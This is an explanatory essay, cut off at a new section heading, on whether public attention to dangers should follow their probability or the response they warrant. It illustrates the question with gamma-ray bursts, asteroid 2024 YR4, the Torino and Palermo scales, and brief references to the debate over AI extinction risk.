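# Should public attention to a danger depend on how likely it is, or on the reaction it calls for?

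## Two standards for how much a danger should be discussed

Public attention to a danger is the space it takes up in the news, politics and ordinary conversation. That space is limited, and scientists, officials, journalists and campaigners disagree about how to divide it. Some hold the likelihood standard, that a danger should get attention in proportion to its probability. Others hold the reaction standard, that attention is right when it leads to a response that fits the danger, given how likely the danger is, how much harm it would do, what anyone can do about it and the drawbacks of the response. The disagreement comes up over vaccines, asteroids, climate change and, in recent years, warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction.

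Gamma-ray bursts and climate change can't show which standard is better, because both standards lead to the same advice about each. A gamma-ray burst is a flash of radiation from a dying star. In an essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker describes how one could irradiate half the planet and destroy the ozone layer. Someone who goes by likelihood will tell the public to forget about bursts because they are so rare, and someone who goes by the reaction will say the same because nobody knows how to stop one. Both will want the public to pay attention to climate change, since it is already happening and people can do a great deal about it. The standards lead to different advice only for unlikely dangers that people can prevent and likely dangers that nobody can do anything about.

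### The case for going by likelihood

The main argument is that humanity has, in Pinker's words, "a finite budget of resources, brainpower and anxiety". Climate change and nuclear war already need most of it, and he thinks that adding exotic scenarios of tiny or unknown probability to the list weakens the sense of urgency about both. He reasons that people are bad at judging small probabilities, so they imagine the scenario instead, and two scenarios that are equally easy to picture may come to seem equally probable.

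A common measure would also protect the public from whoever tells the most gripping story. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) complains that saying AI will doom or save humanity always gets more clicks than calling it a useful tool. Peter Sandman (2016) draws a similar lesson in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* from more than forty years as a risk-communication consultant. He uses the word "outrage" for how upsetting a risk is, regardless of how much harm it is likely to do, and concludes that people mostly think a risk is serious because they are upset about it, much more than the other way round. A danger's probability doesn't rise when people get upset about it. Outsiders can also use probability to check an editor's choices, as researchers do when they compare news coverage with death statistics.

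A less familiar argument for judging by likelihood, and perhaps the best one, is that people can at least try to estimate a probability before deciding what they would like to do about the danger. If the right amount of discussion depends on whether the response is a good one, everyone's politics affects the judgment from the start. Sandman observes that people who like strong regulation and dislike high consumption find it convenient to believe in a grave climate risk, because they would want the remedies anyway. People who are fond of their cars and air conditioning have the opposite motive. He met the same thing in the 1980s, when he campaigned for a freeze on nuclear weapons. Many listeners accepted that the arms race might end in catastrophe, but they feared Soviet domination more.

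For rare dangers, though, there is often no probability to consult, as Pinker himself concedes. Nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the outcomes, so a figure such as 0.001 or 0.00001 mostly reflects how confident the assessor feels. Such a figure can also cause a sensation. In 2016 a group called the Global Priorities Project wrote that the Stern Review, a British study of the economics of climate change, had "suggested" a 0.1 per cent chance of human extinction each year. If that was right, the group added, a typical person was over five times likelier to die in an extinction event than in a car crash, and *The Atlantic* built an article around the comparison. As Sandman recounts, the 0.1 per cent was an assumption in a modelling exercise about how to count future generations, not an estimate of the chance of extinction, and the Project had to publish a correction.

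Someone also has to study a danger before anyone can say how likely it is. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that extinction-scale risks need special attention "if only to make sure that their probability is infinitesimal". Under a strict likelihood standard, a danger nobody has studied would stay unstudied, since nobody has shown it to be likely. This is a good argument for funding research but a weaker one for public attention, because specialists can investigate a probability without the public hearing about it.

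Limited public attention doesn't determine which danger should get less of it. *Munk AI debate*, a commentary on a public debate about AI and extinction, objects that people who call the subject a distraction assume the danger is small, which is what they had to show.

### The case for going by the reaction

Talking about a danger has an effect only if it changes what people do. They may fasten a seat belt, vote for a law or pay for research, but they may also start a war or give up. Under the reaction standard, discussion should be judged by these results, so even an accurate warning can be bad if people respond to it badly.

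In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) judges AI warnings by their effects. He thinks ten years of talk about doom has, on net, made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors take each warning as evidence of how potent the technology must be. Marcus also thinks the danger is remote, but if he is right about investors, this effect would count against the warnings even if extinction were fairly likely.

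Pinker, who makes the scarcity argument, also relies on the reaction standard. He writes that false alarms about catastrophe can themselves be catastrophic, citing the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, which grew out of fear of a nonexistent Soviet lead in missiles, and the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He worries about resignation too. In a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, most of the respondents who expected their way of life to end within a century agreed that, with the future so grim, they had to concentrate on looking after themselves and the people they loved. Sandman describes the same fatalism. Any driver can list ways to avoid a crash, but people asked how to prevent a nuclear war usually answer that nothing can be done, or nothing that one person can do. At that point, Sandman says, insisting on how serious the risk is won't help.

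The way people discuss a danger partly determines how much they can do about it, which makes the reaction standard harder to apply than it sounds. Anyone who uses it has to predict how millions of people will respond to news, and those predictions may be no more reliable than the probabilities that Pinker distrusts.

### Three meanings of "in proportion to the risk"

Both camps can say that attention should be "in proportion to the risk", which obscures much of their disagreement because "risk" has more than one meaning. In ordinary speech it often means only the chance that something will happen, but risk analysts usually mean more than that. Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, gives one common definition, which is the probability of a hazard multiplied by the value of whatever is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that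 thing is to the hazard. By this definition, an unlikely danger can still be a large risk.

Attention could be in proportion to any of the following:

- the probability of the event;
- the expected harm, meaning the probability multiplied by the harm the event would do;
- the harm that attention would avert, which depends as well on preventability, or how far people could stop the event or soften it if they acted.

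An old example from Sandman shows how probability and expected harm differ. Hazard A kills 50 anonymous people a year across a country. Hazard B has a one in ten chance of killing all 5,000 people in a neighbourhood in the next decade. That is 500 expected deaths over ten years, or 50 a year, the same as Hazard A. A should get nearly all the attention if the standard is probability, because its deaths are certain, but the two should get equal shares if the standard is expected harm. Sandman says the public will probably tolerate A but certainly not B.

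Few defenders of the likelihood standard would ignore the size of the harm, and editors don't ignore it either. In 2020 John Mecklin, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, said that the magazine gave about 40 per cent of its attention each to nuclear danger and climate, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review*. Probability alone could not produce that even split, because climate change is already under way and nuclear war is not. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a paper from 2000, suggests that a small chance of a truly catastrophic outcome may carry a higher expected harm than the milder, more likely outcomes that researchers mostly study.

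A simple formula brings in preventability and cost. It is only an illustration, and nobody should expect to fill it in accurately for a real danger:

**benefit of attention = p × L × r − C**

Here p is the probability of the event, L is the harm it would do, and r is the share of that harm that people would avert by acting. C is the loss caused by the response, including whatever is lost when attention moves away from other problems. L and C have to be in the same unit, such as lives. If L is 8 billion lives and p is one in a million, expected deaths are 8,000. If r is one half, attention saves 4,000 expected lives, minus C. If r is zero, it saves none, and attention does net harm whenever C is above zero.

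Three invented hazards, all measured over the same decade, show how far the rankings can diverge.

| Invented hazard | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Share averted by acting | Expected deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatwave | 9 in 10 | 1,000 | 900 | one half | 450 |
| Volcanic eruption | 1 in 100 | 1 million | 10,000 | 1 in 50 | 200 |
| Extinction event | 1 in a million | 8 billion | 8,000 | one half | 4,000 |

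The heatwave is the most likely, the eruption has the highest expected harm, and acting against the extinction event would save the most. An editor could put any of the three on the front page and say the choice was based on risk.

The order can change again when we count the resources each response uses. Suppose preparing for the extinction event takes money and effort that could have saved 5,000 lives elsewhere. The benefit becomes 4,000 minus 5,000, a net loss of 1,000 lives. Warning people about a heatwave takes far less. If those resources could have saved 50 lives elsewhere, the warning still brings a net gain of 400 lives.

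The formula shows whether a given response is worth having, but not how much coverage the danger should get. The hundredth article about a heatwave surely does less good than the first. The r in the formula should include only what *public* attention adds. If engineers would fix a fault anyway, telling everyone about it averts very little harm.

L is the most awkward term. The 8 billion counts only people now alive, and Benthall points out that the loss in an extinction could include every human life from then until the sun burns out. If we count a thousand times as many lives, the expected number saved for the same one-in-a-million event rises to 4 million. If we keep adding future people, almost any story about extinction, however thin the evidence for it, will outrank almost any ordinary danger. Some readers will take that as a reason to care more about extinction, and others as a reason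 to distrust the arithmetic. A defender of the likelihood standard can fairly say that judging dangers by their probability guards against this kind of runaway result.

When the response requires little sacrifice, though, the exact probability may not matter much. By the formula, acting is worthwhile whenever p is greater than C ÷ (L × r). If 8 billion lives are at stake, half of them could be saved, and the response imposes a burden equivalent to losing 400 lives, the threshold is one in ten million. Two people's estimates may differ a thousandfold and both be above it.

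In the podcast *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (Borel and Rothschild, 2024), the hosts asked Daniel Kokotajlo, a former forecaster at OpenAI, and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which both took to mean AI able to do any economically valuable task. Kokotajlo gave a 50 per cent chance that someone would build it by the end of 2027. Narayanan put the chance at no more than 1 per cent for 2029 or 2030, and said that one in a million was a perfectly reasonable figure. But he also guessed that policy might be easier to agree on than forecasts, and when Kokotajlo later proposed laws to make companies report their progress to the government and the public, Narayanan strongly supported them.

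The two men agreed on reporting rules, which are a small burden compared with, say, a halt to AI development, and they never had to agree on anything that drastic. Kokotajlo also said that if AGI were still 15 years away, it would be too early to regulate it. Even for someone who cares mainly about the response, then, likelihood determines which responses are justified.

### Whether a forecast already includes the response

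A danger's stated likelihood can mean how likely it is if nobody does anything, or how likely it is given what people will probably do. Forecasters often don't say which they mean.

Suppose a flood is approaching a town behind a levee. If nobody lays sandbags, there is a 40 per cent chance that the water breaks through and kills 1,000 people. If the residents turn out to lay them, the chance drops to 5 per cent. A forecaster who expects them to turn out may honestly announce 5 per cent. But a resident who goes by likelihood hears the low number and stays at home. If everyone reasons like that, the chance is back at 40 per cent, and the forecast is wrong partly because it was announced.

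The same mistake makes the formula give the wrong answer. Its p must be the chance without a response, because r already accounts for the response. In the levee town, sandbags remove seven-eighths of the danger, so they avert 350 expected deaths. Using 5 per cent, the chance with sandbags, would give about 44.

Kokotajlo's estimates show how easily the two standards get mixed. He put the chance of some sort of AI catastrophe at about 70 per cent. As an example of the other 30 per cent, he described a world in which reporting rules pass, the public debates the issue and the various interests reach a deal. His 70 per cent therefore already allows for some chance that people respond well. Someone who took it as the danger if nobody acts would underestimate that danger.

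A warning can also look false afterwards because people heeded it. "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming", wrote the philosopher Hans Jonas, quoted in a review in the Claremont Review of Books. He thought it very unjust to mock alarmists later because things had not turned out so badly. He was right, but alarmists who were simply mistaken can use the same defence, and it takes more evidence to tell them apart from those whose warnings worked.

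The "Y2K bug" shows what such evidence might be. Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and experts warned that at the start of 2000 they would read the date as 1900 and crash. The world spent about $100 billion on repairs, very little went wrong, and the programmers took the credit. Pinker counts the affair as a false alarm, arguing that many countries and small businesses had made no preparations and had no problems either. Comparing those who acted with those who didn't is the right kind of test, but it is less reliable here because a firm that did nothing may still have been running software that its supplier had repaired. The comparison is also better evidence about whether the full $100 billion was necessary than about whether the fault was real.

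### Judging a reaction by what people knew

A warning may have been right to give even if it really was false. Suppose there is a one-in-twenty chance of an epidemic that would kill 100,000 people, and that preparing would save half of them but do harm equivalent to 100 deaths. Preparing would save 2,500 lives on average, so it is clearly worth doing. Nineteen times out of twenty, no epidemic comes and the preparations look foolish. Over twenty such scares, a country that always prepared could expect to save 50,000 people, while the preparations would do harm equivalent to 2,000 deaths. If a country fired its health officials after every false alarm, its officials would soon stop giving warnings.

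The law already judges some conduct this way. A driver can be guilty of recklessness without having hit anyone, because we expect drivers to think about what could happen. The philosopher Huw Price (2023) quotes his fellow philosopher Heather Douglas on this example in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, where his own rule is that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Douglas also compares hospitals with courts. An emergency room will treat many people for heart attacks they are not having so as to miss as few real ones as possible, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go so as not to convict the innocent. They differ because their mistakes have different consequences, not because either is careless about the truth.

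Hindsight misleads in the other direction too. The day before the space shuttle *Challenger* flew in January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied seals for its booster rockets argued for hours that the weather was too cold to launch. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, the American space agency, and the seven crew members died. Price cites the physicist Richard Feynman's report on the disaster, in which NASA engineers estimated the general risk of losing a shuttle at about one in a hundred launches, while management said it aimed for one in 100,000. At one in a hundred, a shuttle launched recklessly would nearly always return safely. If *Challenger* had returned safely, the decision to overrule the engineers would have been just as bad, but hardly anyone would have heard of it.

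Pinker's examples of harmful false alarms need the same care. Iraq turned out to have no nuclear weapons programme, but that alone does not show that the alarm of 2002 and 2003 was unreasonable. The stronger criticism, which many people made at the time, is that the evidence was thin and a war would kill a great many people whether or not the weapons existed. In the formula, p was doubtful, while C was very large and nearly certain.

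Judging people by what they knew is not meant to excuse ignorance. Someone who could have checked a rumour with one telephone call, and didn't, is responsible for not knowing what the call would have told them. Evidence also keeps arriving after an alarm. An official who was right to order precautions in the spring may have good reason by the autumn to think the danger has passed. Continuing the precautions is then a new decision, because the probability of harm and the burden of the precautions have changed.

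## Gamma-ray bursts and asteroids, two rare dangers of which one can be averted

In any given century, Earth is very unlikely to be hit by either a gamma-ray burst close enough to harm life or an asteroid large enough to end a civilisation. Going by likelihood alone, the public could ignore both. But nobody can stop a burst or detect it before it arrives, whereas astronomers can find an asteroid decades ahead, and NASA has shown that a spacecraft can push one.

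### What a nearby burst would do

Gamma-ray bursts come from the collapse of very massive stars, and probably also from collisions between the dense remnants of dead stars. They are bright enough for satellites to detect from across the observable universe. Only a burst in our galaxy could do much harm on Earth, and one of its narrow beams of radiation would have to point at us.

A gamma-ray burst would harm life on Earth by depleting the ozone layer. Gamma rays split nitrogen molecules high in the atmosphere, and the loose atoms react with oxygen to make nitrogen oxides. One of these, nitric oxide, takes an oxygen atom from ozone and leaves ordinary oxygen. Further reactions restore the nitric oxide, so it can destroy more ozone. With less ozone, more of the sun's ultraviolet-B light, which burns skin and damages DNA, reaches the ground.

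Thomas, Jackman and colleagues ran the first computer model of such an event in *Terrestrial Ozone Depletion Due to a Milky Way Gamma-Ray Burst*. They assumed a ten-second burst delivering 100 kilojoules to each square metre, about as much energy as direct sunlight brings in a little over a minute. In the model, ozone fell by 35 per cent on average worldwide and by 55 per cent at some latitudes, and significant losses lasted for more than five years. Halving the ozone roughly triples the ultraviolet-B at the surface. Thomas and colleagues think widespread extinctions would be likely, although they are extrapolating from how sensitive modern organisms are to ultraviolet-B.

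They also think a burst within about 6,500 light-years has probably struck the Earth at least once in the past billion years. In *Did a gamma-ray burst initiate the late Ordovician mass extinction?*, Melott, Lieberman and colleagues estimate that there are two or more dangerous bursts per billion years. At one burst per billion years, the chance per century is one in ten million, and at two it is one in five million.

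Melott and colleagues suspect that a gamma-ray burst helped to cause the mass extinction at the end of the Ordovician period, about 440 million years ago. One reason, given in *Climatic and Biogeochemical Effects of a Galactic Gamma-Ray Burst*, is that creatures living near the surface or in shallow water fared worse than others. Ultraviolet light would produce that pattern because it doesn't reach far down into water. A burst might also explain why the planet cooled sharply at the time. According to *Gamma-Ray Bursts and the Earth*, it would fill the upper air with nitrogen dioxide, a brown gas that blocks some of the sunlight.

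The hypothesis is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Geologists already had a probable cause, the cooling itself. When ice sheets grow, sea level falls and shallow seas drain, so an ice age with no burst would also have been hard on shallow-water animals. If a burst could also have caused the cooling, it is difficult to say how the rocks would look different without one. Nobody has found a physical trace of a burst, comparable to the iridium layer left by the asteroid that hit at the end of the age of dinosaurs. The ozone model is not independent support either, since six of the nine scientists who proposed the Ordovician link also worked on the model. Even *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019), which finds the extinction particularly compatible with a burst, calls the extinction's cause unproven. At a rate of two per billion years, it is more likely than not that a burst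 has hit in the last 500 million years, but that rate gives no reason to date one to this extinction.

### A burst with a 1 per cent chance and no defence

Gamma-ray bursts deserve little public attention under either standard, because their odds are one in five million per century and there is no known defence. Nobody could give a warning, because the radiation travels at the speed of light and no sign of a burst could reach us before it.

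Suppose astronomers found an unstable star nearby, aimed at us, and put the chance of a harmful burst this century at 1 per cent, but there was still no defence. A harmful burst would be about 50,000 times more likely than it is now, so under the likelihood standard it would deserve front-page coverage. Under the reaction standard, it would deserve no more attention than it does now. The share of harm averted in the formula for the benefit of attention would still be zero, so attention would only cause worry and take time from other problems.

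Many patients with an incurable illness want their doctor to tell them, because they would spend their remaining time differently. That reason for telling people is weaker here, because a 1 per cent chance spread over a hundred years would give few people grounds to change their plans.

A better reason for telling them is that engineers may later find a defence they don't have now. In 1900 nobody could have deflected an asteroid either. If astronomers had decided then that asteroids were not worth mentioning, probably nobody would later have paid for the telescopes. People can also usually prepare for a danger they cannot prevent. Even if nobody could stop the burst, governments could prepare for five years of thin ozone by storing food or by breeding crops that tolerate more ultraviolet light.

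The likelihood standard has an advantage here. If specialists keep a danger quiet because they see no way to prevent it, nobody else can challenge their judgment. But publishing the estimate and paying for research would bring most of that benefit. Weekly headlines would mostly add to the fatalism that Pinker and Sandman describe, so even at a likelihood of 1 per cent, I expect the reaction standard would favour openness without a publicity campaign.

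### Finding asteroids and pushing them

Unlike gamma-ray bursts, asteroids are a danger that people have spent decades looking for, and people arguing about AI often cite them as the rare danger that society handles sensibly. The European Space Agency's *Newsletter February 2025* (2025) reports that astronomers knew of 37,365 asteroids with orbits that bring them near the Earth's by the start of that month. The agency's risk list had 1,743 objects with some chance of hitting us, though for nearly all of them the chance was tiny.

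Astronomers think they have found more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, which could do damage worldwide, but fewer than half of those over 140 metres. They know of only a small fraction of those a few tens of metres across, which can still do harm. In 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia, damaging more than 7,200 buildings and injuring over 1,500 people. In 1908 a somewhat larger one flattened about 80 million trees near the Tunguska river in Siberia.

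Finding an asteroid is useful mainly if someone can then move it. NASA tried this in September 2022 with the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), which crashed a spacecraft weighing roughly half a tonne into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide that orbits a bigger one. Neither asteroid threatened the Earth. NASA chose the pair because telescopes could time Dimorphos's orbit before and after the crash. The orbit had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes, and the crash shortened it by about 32 minutes, well over the 73 seconds NASA had set as the minimum for success.

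The crash changed the speed of Dimorphos by only about 3 millimetres per second, so a defender needs to act early. A rock 60 metres wide has less than a tenth of the mass of Dimorphos, and a rough calculation suggests that a similar crash would change its speed by about 4 centimetres per second. Over eight years, that would shift the rock about 10,000 kilometres, which is more than the Earth's radius of 6,400 kilometres, but over four years it would shift it only about 5,000. The calculation leaves out orbital effects, which often increase the shift, and a hard push could also break the rock into pieces. Still, the same spacecraft might save a city if it reached the rock eight years before the expected impact, but fail if it arrived only four years before.

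### The Torino and Palermo scales

In 1999 the International Astronomical Union adopted the Torino scale to help astronomers tell the public which discoveries matter. It runs from 0 to 10 and combines the probability of an impact with the energy it would release. NASA's published description of level 1 says there is "no cause for public attention or public concern". Levels 3 and 4 are for a chance of at least 1 per cent of a collision that could cause local destruction (level 3) or regional devastation (level 4). Under NASA's wording, both merit attention from the public and officials only if the asteroid would arrive within ten years. Levels 5 to 7 cover graver threats that are still uncertain, and 8 to 10 are for certain collisions.

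This is about as close as any field has come to a written rule for public attention, and it mixes the two standards. The 1 per cent line concerns likelihood. The ten-year condition is harder to justify that way, since a 1 per cent chance is the same whether the date is 2032 or 2082. It makes more sense if attention is meant to get people to act, because a possible impact in 2082 leaves plenty of time to observe the asteroid first.

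Astronomers also worry about how people react to the wording of warnings. *Impact risk scale revised* (Adler, 2005) describes how they toned down the scale after five years of controversial warnings. They changed the label for levels 2 to 4 from "meriting concern" to "meriting attention by astronomers". The old phrase tended to scare people, according to Science News Explores' *Killers from Outer Space*. The British researcher Benny Peiser was unimpressed, objecting in *Asteroid Threat Scale Revised* that astronomers flag objects before they have enough data to know where the objects are going.

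Specialists use a second measure, the Palermo scale, to decide which objects most need telescope time. Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002), in *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, proposed it as a comparison between one predicted impact and the ordinary risk from all asteroids and comets:

**PS = log10[p / (f × T)], with f = 0.03 × E^(−0.8)**

PS is the score, p is the probability of the predicted impact, and T is the number of years until it would happen. E is the energy it would release, in megatons of TNT. f is the chance per year of any impact with at least that much energy, so f × T is the background risk between now and the predicted date. A score of 0 means the predicted impact is as likely as the background risk. A score of −2 means it is a hundredth as likely, and +1 means ten times as likely.

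On 31 January 2025, the asteroid 2024 YR4 had about a 1.5 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032, and an impact would have released about 8 megatons.

- With E = 8, f is 0.03 × 8^(−0.8), or about 0.0057 per year.
- With T = 7.9 years, f × T is about 0.045.
- p / (f × T) is 0.015 / 0.045, or about one third.
- The logarithm of one third is about −0.48.

ESA's own figure for that day was −0.43, and the difference is due to rounding. Chesley and colleagues suggest that the public should be moderately interested in a score above −2, and should be aware of a score above 0 and perhaps concerned about it. By that guide, this asteroid deserved some interest but no alarm.

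The score depends heavily on f. The formula implies an 8-megaton impact somewhere on Earth about every 176 years, a rate that Chesley and colleagues took from a 1994 estimate based largely on craters on the Moon. Davide Farnocchia, who calculates orbits at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, puts the interval for asteroids of this size at about 5,000 years in *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (2025). With his interval, the same asteroid on the same day scores about +1, which makes it ten times likelier than the background risk instead of a third as likely. Even for asteroids, whose orbits make them one of the most calculable dangers, specialists' estimates of the background rate can differ nearly thirtyfold.

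How soon an impact might happen also matters. The expected energy of an impact is its probability multiplied by its energy, much like expected harm. Chesley and colleagues calculate 160 megatons for Eros, a large asteroid with roughly a one in a million chance of hitting the Earth about a million years from now. That is more than 600 times the figure for 2024 YR4 at its most threatening. Yet no editor would give Eros 600 times the coverage, and its Palermo score is only −3.9, because so many other impacts are likely to happen first.

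### Asteroid 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile, part of the NASA-funded ATLAS survey, discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it had passed the Earth. It was about 60 metres wide, and the first calculations gave it a 0.05 per cent chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. Within days it reached level 1 on the Torino scale, as two or three asteroids a year do. Usually a few more observations bring the level back to zero, but this time the probability kept rising.

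On 27 January 2025, three centres in the United States and Europe that calculate orbits separately agreed that the chance of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth had passed 1 per cent. That put it at level 3 on the Torino scale, the highest rating since 2004, when the much larger Apophis briefly reached level 4. Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a collaboration of observatories and space agencies, notified the United Nations. According to *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review that NASA commissioned from an Air Force colonel, IAWN had never done so before outside an exercise.

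BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Chance of asteroid hitting Earth is practically zero* (2025) reports that NASA's published estimate of the chance of impact rose from 1.2 per cent to 3.1 per cent on 18 February, then fell to 1.5 per cent the next day and 0.28 per cent the day after. ESA's estimate peaked at 2.8 per cent. On 24 February, IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) gave the chance as 0.004 per cent, or one in 26,000.

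The rise and sudden fall are what good measurements should produce, not a sign that someone corrected a mistake. Early on, astronomers knew only that in December 2032 the asteroid would be somewhere along a very long strip of space that included the Earth. If the strip were 1.27 million kilometres long and every position equally likely, the Earth, which is about 12,700 kilometres wide, would fill 1 per cent of it, so the chance of an impact would be 1 per cent. Better observations might shorten the strip to 420,000 kilometres. If the Earth were still inside, the chance would rise to 3 per cent, even though the asteroid had not changed course. Shortening the strip again would probably leave the Earth outside it, and the chance would drop to almost nothing.

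Farnocchia told an IAWN meeting on 4 February that the probability would most likely fall below 0.1 per cent, but would exceed 20 per cent in the worst case he had simulated. The current figure can be correct even if it will probably fall, though people sometimes hear such a forecast as an admission that it is too high. If the chance is 3 per cent, further observation will take it to zero in 97 cases out of 100 and towards certainty in the other three, so the average is still 3 per cent.

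Meanwhile, the asteroid was fading. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026), in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, recount that moonlight prevented new observations for about a week in mid-February. When the sky was dark again, only large telescopes could detect the asteroid, and their measurements in the second half of the month ruled out the impact. If they had failed, astronomers would have had to wait for another good look until 2028, only four years before the possible impact.

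### Whether the coverage was a mistake

In four weeks, by Borzych's count, interviews with specialists at NASA, ESA and elsewhere led to more than 75 news reports. Many used the phrase "city killer". The Journal, an Irish news site, quoted Bruce Betts of the Planetary Society, a space-advocacy group, as saying the asteroid could "wipe out the whole city" if it came down on Paris, London or New York. A few months later Stahl (2025), the society's science editor, complained about such headlines in *How astronomers rank dangerous asteroids (and what that means for you)*. Stahl compares them to the boy who cried wolf and fears that people will ignore the one warning that matters.

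The coverage matched the likelihood of an impact fairly well. It became widespread at about the 1 per cent threshold that astronomers had set years before, and press enquiries grew as the probability rose. However, the background risk from undiscovered asteroids gets no headlines. With the Palermo formula's rate, that risk was larger than even the peak risk from 2024 YR4, which gives some reason to criticise the focus on one asteroid. With Farnocchia's rate, 2024 YR4 was about 20 times likelier to hit than all the others of its size combined, so singling it out was reasonable.

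The asteroid was fairly called a "city killer", but the name is a poor guide to the expected harm, because most of the Earth's surface is ocean or thinly populated land. If, for illustration, one impact in a hundred struck a large city and killed a million people, and the rest killed nobody, a 3 per cent chance of impact would mean 300 expected deaths. Some outlets gave readers what they needed to keep the danger in proportion. Live Science put the odds in its headline, *'City-killer' asteroid has a 1-in-43 chance of smashing into Earth in 2032*, and explained that the object was too small to end civilisation.

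Knowing what the specialists planned to do at each stage helps in applying the reaction standard. The thresholds come from the IAWN notice, Borzych's review and the IAWN (2025) summary of the February meeting.

| Response | When it starts |
|---|---|
| Extra telescope observations | As soon as an object looks unusual, often far below 1 per cent |
| Warning to the United Nations | Above 1 per cent, for objects over 10 metres wide |
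| Planning for space missions | Above 1 per cent, for objects over 50 metres wide that could hit within 50 years |
| Planning on the ground | Above 10 per cent |

The most disruptive response sensibly requires the highest probability, but even these thresholds were only guidance. Although 2024 YR4 met the conditions for mission planning, the space agencies decided on 5 February to wait until the end of April or May, when they would have all the data they were going to get. They expected to lose little time by waiting. The fitting response was therefore to point more telescopes at the asteroid, and at least 63 observatories and other instruments contributed over 500 observations.

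Public attention added little to that effort, and readers of the 75 articles could only wait. Andrew Rivkin, the astronomer who led the request for time on the James Webb Space Telescope, heard about the asteroid on 14 January from the former astronaut Rusty Schweickart. Specialists set up a shared Slack channel three days later. Both events came before the official warning.

Silence would still have been worse. The probabilities were already on public websites, so a space agency that refused to discuss them would have seemed to be hiding something. If the chance of impact had stayed at a few per cent until the asteroid faded from view, governments might have had to pay for a mission before they knew whether they needed one. Voters who had already heard of the asteroid would have been better prepared for the debate over that spending. They were unlikely to need this preparation, but it took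 very little effort from anyone.

NASA and ESA considered the public's reaction throughout. NASA made few statements early on, to avoid overdramatising an impact that probably would not happen. ESA advised its European partners to point out that a 1 per cent chance of impact is also a 99 per cent chance of a miss. NASA also held back a detailed map of where the asteroid might land, reasoning that a line across the globe would not show how much of the possible path lay safely out in space.

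The two standards conflict over the map. People living under the possible path were more likely to be harmed than people far from it, so by the standard of likelihood they deserved to hear more. The standard of reaction counted against publishing a map in January 2025, because it would have frightened people who could take no useful precaution for years. NASA's choice was defensible because the next observations were only weeks away. It would have been much harder to defend if the probability had stayed high into the summer.

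Stahl's worry about false alarms is reasonable, but asteroids offer little evidence for or against it. Only three have ever been rated above level 1 on the Torino scale: Apophis in 2004, 2004 VD17 in 2006 and 2024 YR4. Three scares in twenty years are probably too few to reduce public trust. Scares may become more frequent, though. NASA expects the new Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile and its own NEO Surveyor space telescope, due for launch no earlier than September 2027, to find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as astronomers can find now. With more discoveries, there will be more asteroids whose estimated chance of impact rises at first and then falls.

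Better instruments can also shorten a scare. Radar measures an asteroid's path very precisely, but only while the asteroid is close. The Goldstone radar in California could have observed 2024 YR4 only until around 29 December, just as the asteroid was reaching level 1. The more powerful Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico could have observed it later, but it had collapsed in 2020. Lance Benner, a radar specialist at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, told Borzych that observations from Arecibo would probably have allowed the asteroid to be taken off the risk list early on. If so, a radar that powerful would have spared the public most of the episode, and paying for one would be a more useful reaction than worrying about an impact in 2032.

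### The remaining chance of a Moon impact

After the danger to the Earth had passed, 2024 YR4 still had about a 4 per cent chance of hitting the Moon. Wiegert, Brown and colleagues (2025) calculated in *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta* that an impact could throw as much as 100 million kilograms of lunar rock into space. If the asteroid struck in certain places on the Moon, satellites near the Earth could take years' worth of ordinary meteoroid hits within days. The chance of a strike in such a place was about 1 per cent.

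A danger to satellites calls for a response from their operators, and there was time to prepare one. Barbee (2025), in *Space Mission Options for Reconnaissance and Mitigation of Asteroid 2024 YR4*, studied missions to inspect or deflect the asteroid. Deen and Lam (2026), in *2024 YR4*, tried a cheaper way to determine its path. They searched old survey images and found what seemed to be the asteroid in pictures from 2016. If they were right, it would pass about 22,000 kilometres from the Moon's centre.

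New observations soon supported them. In *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) used the Webb telescope to photograph the asteroid on 18 and 26 February 2026, when it was far too faint for any telescope on the ground. They estimated that it would pass 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre, give or take 800, and ruled out any impact with the Earth for the next hundred years. NASA (2026) announced the result on 5 March, and ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* confirmed it.

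The news had still not reached everyone more than six months later. On 28 September 2026, the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24 published *Earth is in the clear* (2026), reporting in the headline that the "city killer" might hit the Moon. By then the asteroid posed no danger to the Moon, and satellite operators had nothing to prepare for.

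## Everyday causes of death and the news

American officials record a cause for every death, so researchers can compare the risk of dying from heart disease, cancer or murder with how much newspapers cover each one. They have done this since the 1970s and have never found a close match.

### Counting deaths and articles

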